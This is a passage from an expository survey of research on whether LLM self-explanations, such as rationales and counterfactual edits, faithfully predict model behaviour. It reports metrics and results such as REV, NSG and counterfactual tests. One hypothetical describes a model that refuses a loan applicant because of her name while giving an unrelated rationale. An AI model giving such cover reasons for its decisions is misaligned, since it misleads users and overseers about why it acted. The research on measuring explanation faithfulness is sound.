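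$$\text{REV}(x,y,r)=-\log g'[b](y)+\log g[r,b](y)$$

Here $g'$ and $g$ are language models trained to predict the label, $g'$ from the empty rationale alone and $g$ from both rationales together. A positive score means the rationale adds information that supports the label, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it does not support the label.

For the refused applicant, $b$ could be "A lender should refuse someone with a job but no guarantor or collateral." A rationale might add that the lender could not recover its money if she stopped paying. If $g'$ gives refusal a probability of 0.80 and $g$ gives it 0.95, the rationale scores 0.25 bits.

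REV estimates *conditional V-information*, the information that a given family of models can extract from one variable about another, beyond what a baseline provides. The restriction to a family of models is essential because the empty rationale already contains the label. An ideal reader would always recover the label from it, so every rationale would score zero. Positive scores are possible only because $g'$ does not always recover the label from $b$.

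On a set of commonsense questions, human-written rationales scored highest under REV and under two earlier metrics based on accuracy. Empty rationales also scored high under the earlier metrics, but low under REV.

REV does not test whether the model used the rationale. If a model refused our applicant because of her name but wrote the sentence about recovering money, that sentence would still score 0.25 bits. A rationale for a wrong answer can also score well. *RORA* (2024) uses the same framework with a different training objective. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) applies REV to generated text instead of labels and finds that its rationales give useful information for rewriting negative thoughts more positively.

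### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A model can imitate both objectives when it explains its own answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers three styles of self-explanation: the model lists the words that mattered, removes them from the input, or rewrites the input so that its answer would change. Rerunning the model on the edited input tests the last two styles directly.

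For our prompt, a model might suggest the edit "She has a guarantor and valuable collateral", which would flip the answer but change more than necessary. It might instead suggest "She has a relative who may act as guarantor", a smaller edit that may not flip the answer. To check, we have to run the edited prompt in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer is not in the model's context.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both properties exactly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each input had two to four features, and each dataset contained every combination of their values (1,600 to 1,936 inputs). They ran each model on every input, so they could find the closest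 input that changed its answer.

They measured how much farther the model's own counterfactual was from the original than this closest flip. On their scale, a distance of 1 separates opposite extremes of the dataset. The table shows the results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The excess distances are only for the counterfactuals that worked.

| Request to o3 | Measure | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
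|---|---|---|---|---|
| a counterfactual | share that changed the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a counterfactual | excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| a counterfactual | exactly the closest flip | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| the smallest counterfactual | excess distance | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| the smallest counterfactual | exactly the closest flip | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When asked for the smallest change that would flip a prediction, o3 produced edits that flipped it about 40% of the time. Across the seven models, the share of edits that flipped the prediction on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest such edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

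The edits that always worked were often extreme. In 46% of cases where o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors. That answer would be the same for almost any model of house prices, so it gives little information about o3.

Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes of the failed edits. Unstable answers were not the main cause, since 91.4% of the failed edits from one Llama model still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited input. Instructing the model to make this prediction raised its share of working edits only from 21.4%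 to 23.3%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on a wider range of texts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the size of the edits that worked in the new-conversation test, as a percentage of the longer text's length.

| Task | Edit works in a new conversation | Edit works in the same conversation | Size of edit |
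|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| Income from census data | 67% | 99% | 9% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 48% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 42% |
| School math problems | 13% | 61% | 5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 87% | 69% | 38% |

The math task required a specific new answer, between 1 and 10 higher than the original. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which gives 16. A Llama model was asked to revise the problem so that the answer became 25. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25, but the model changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer is then 22, and the model itself answered 26.

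Across all seven models, at most 13% of the math edits worked in a new conversation, while between 17% and 86% worked in the same one. The same conversation contains the target number, so a model can repeat it without solving the revised problem. Testing in the same conversation can therefore make self-explanations look much better than they are.

### Larger models and guided edits

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. On the reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Larger models also concentrated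 their edits more on words that people had marked as evidence.

Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but free text has too many possible edits to identify the smallest one that changes the model's prediction. These results therefore do not show that larger models can find that edit.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of explanation. The model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only those. This usually made the edits smaller and closer to the human markings. The researchers conclude that it also made the edits less faithful, but their results are mixed. Compared with the basic request, the share of working edits rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine. It fell in all six settings with the three largest Qwen models, so listing the words first seems to hurt most where the basic request already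 works well.

### Predicting the model's next answer

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures whether an explanation of one answer helps a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, with the explanation that people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

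Suppose that, for our prompt, the model explains its refusal by citing only the missing collateral. This is a real cause, but adding a guarantor would also flip the decision, and a reader relying on the explanation would wrongly predict that a guarantor makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's *precision*. A reader uses the explanation to infer the model's answers to related questions, where it allows an inference, and precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

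Precision does not account for what a reader could have guessed without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The score is the share of a reader's errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 33%. The evaluation covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of inputs about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The inputs in each pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers.

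Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. They helped most on diabetes predictions (42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

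Newer models do better than the weakest ones, but the improvement levels off. The score rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Explanations from the smallest Qwen model misled all five readers in 15.1% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. This test does not require a model to find the smallest change that flips its own prediction, so it does not show whether these models have overcome the failures found in 2025.

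Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have privileged self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence of such knowledge. But the replacements still gave the reader about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it does not depend on a model's self-knowledge.

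### Measured attributions against self-explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two sources of explanation on the same test. They perturbed the input to find the most influential part of a passage, then described it in a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also asked the models to explain themselves. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

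| Explanation | Source | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most influential sentence | measured | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| most influential word or phrase | measured | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| explanation after the answer | model's own account | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| reasoning before the answer | model's own account | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A measured sentence helped more than an explanation written after the answer, but less than the model's step-by-step reasoning. Much of the reasoning's benefit came from information about the passage, since Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. In one published example, the reasoning discusses the subject of the follow-up question, so overlap between the questions may also have contributed.

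Human readers benefit much less than these automatic ones. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.
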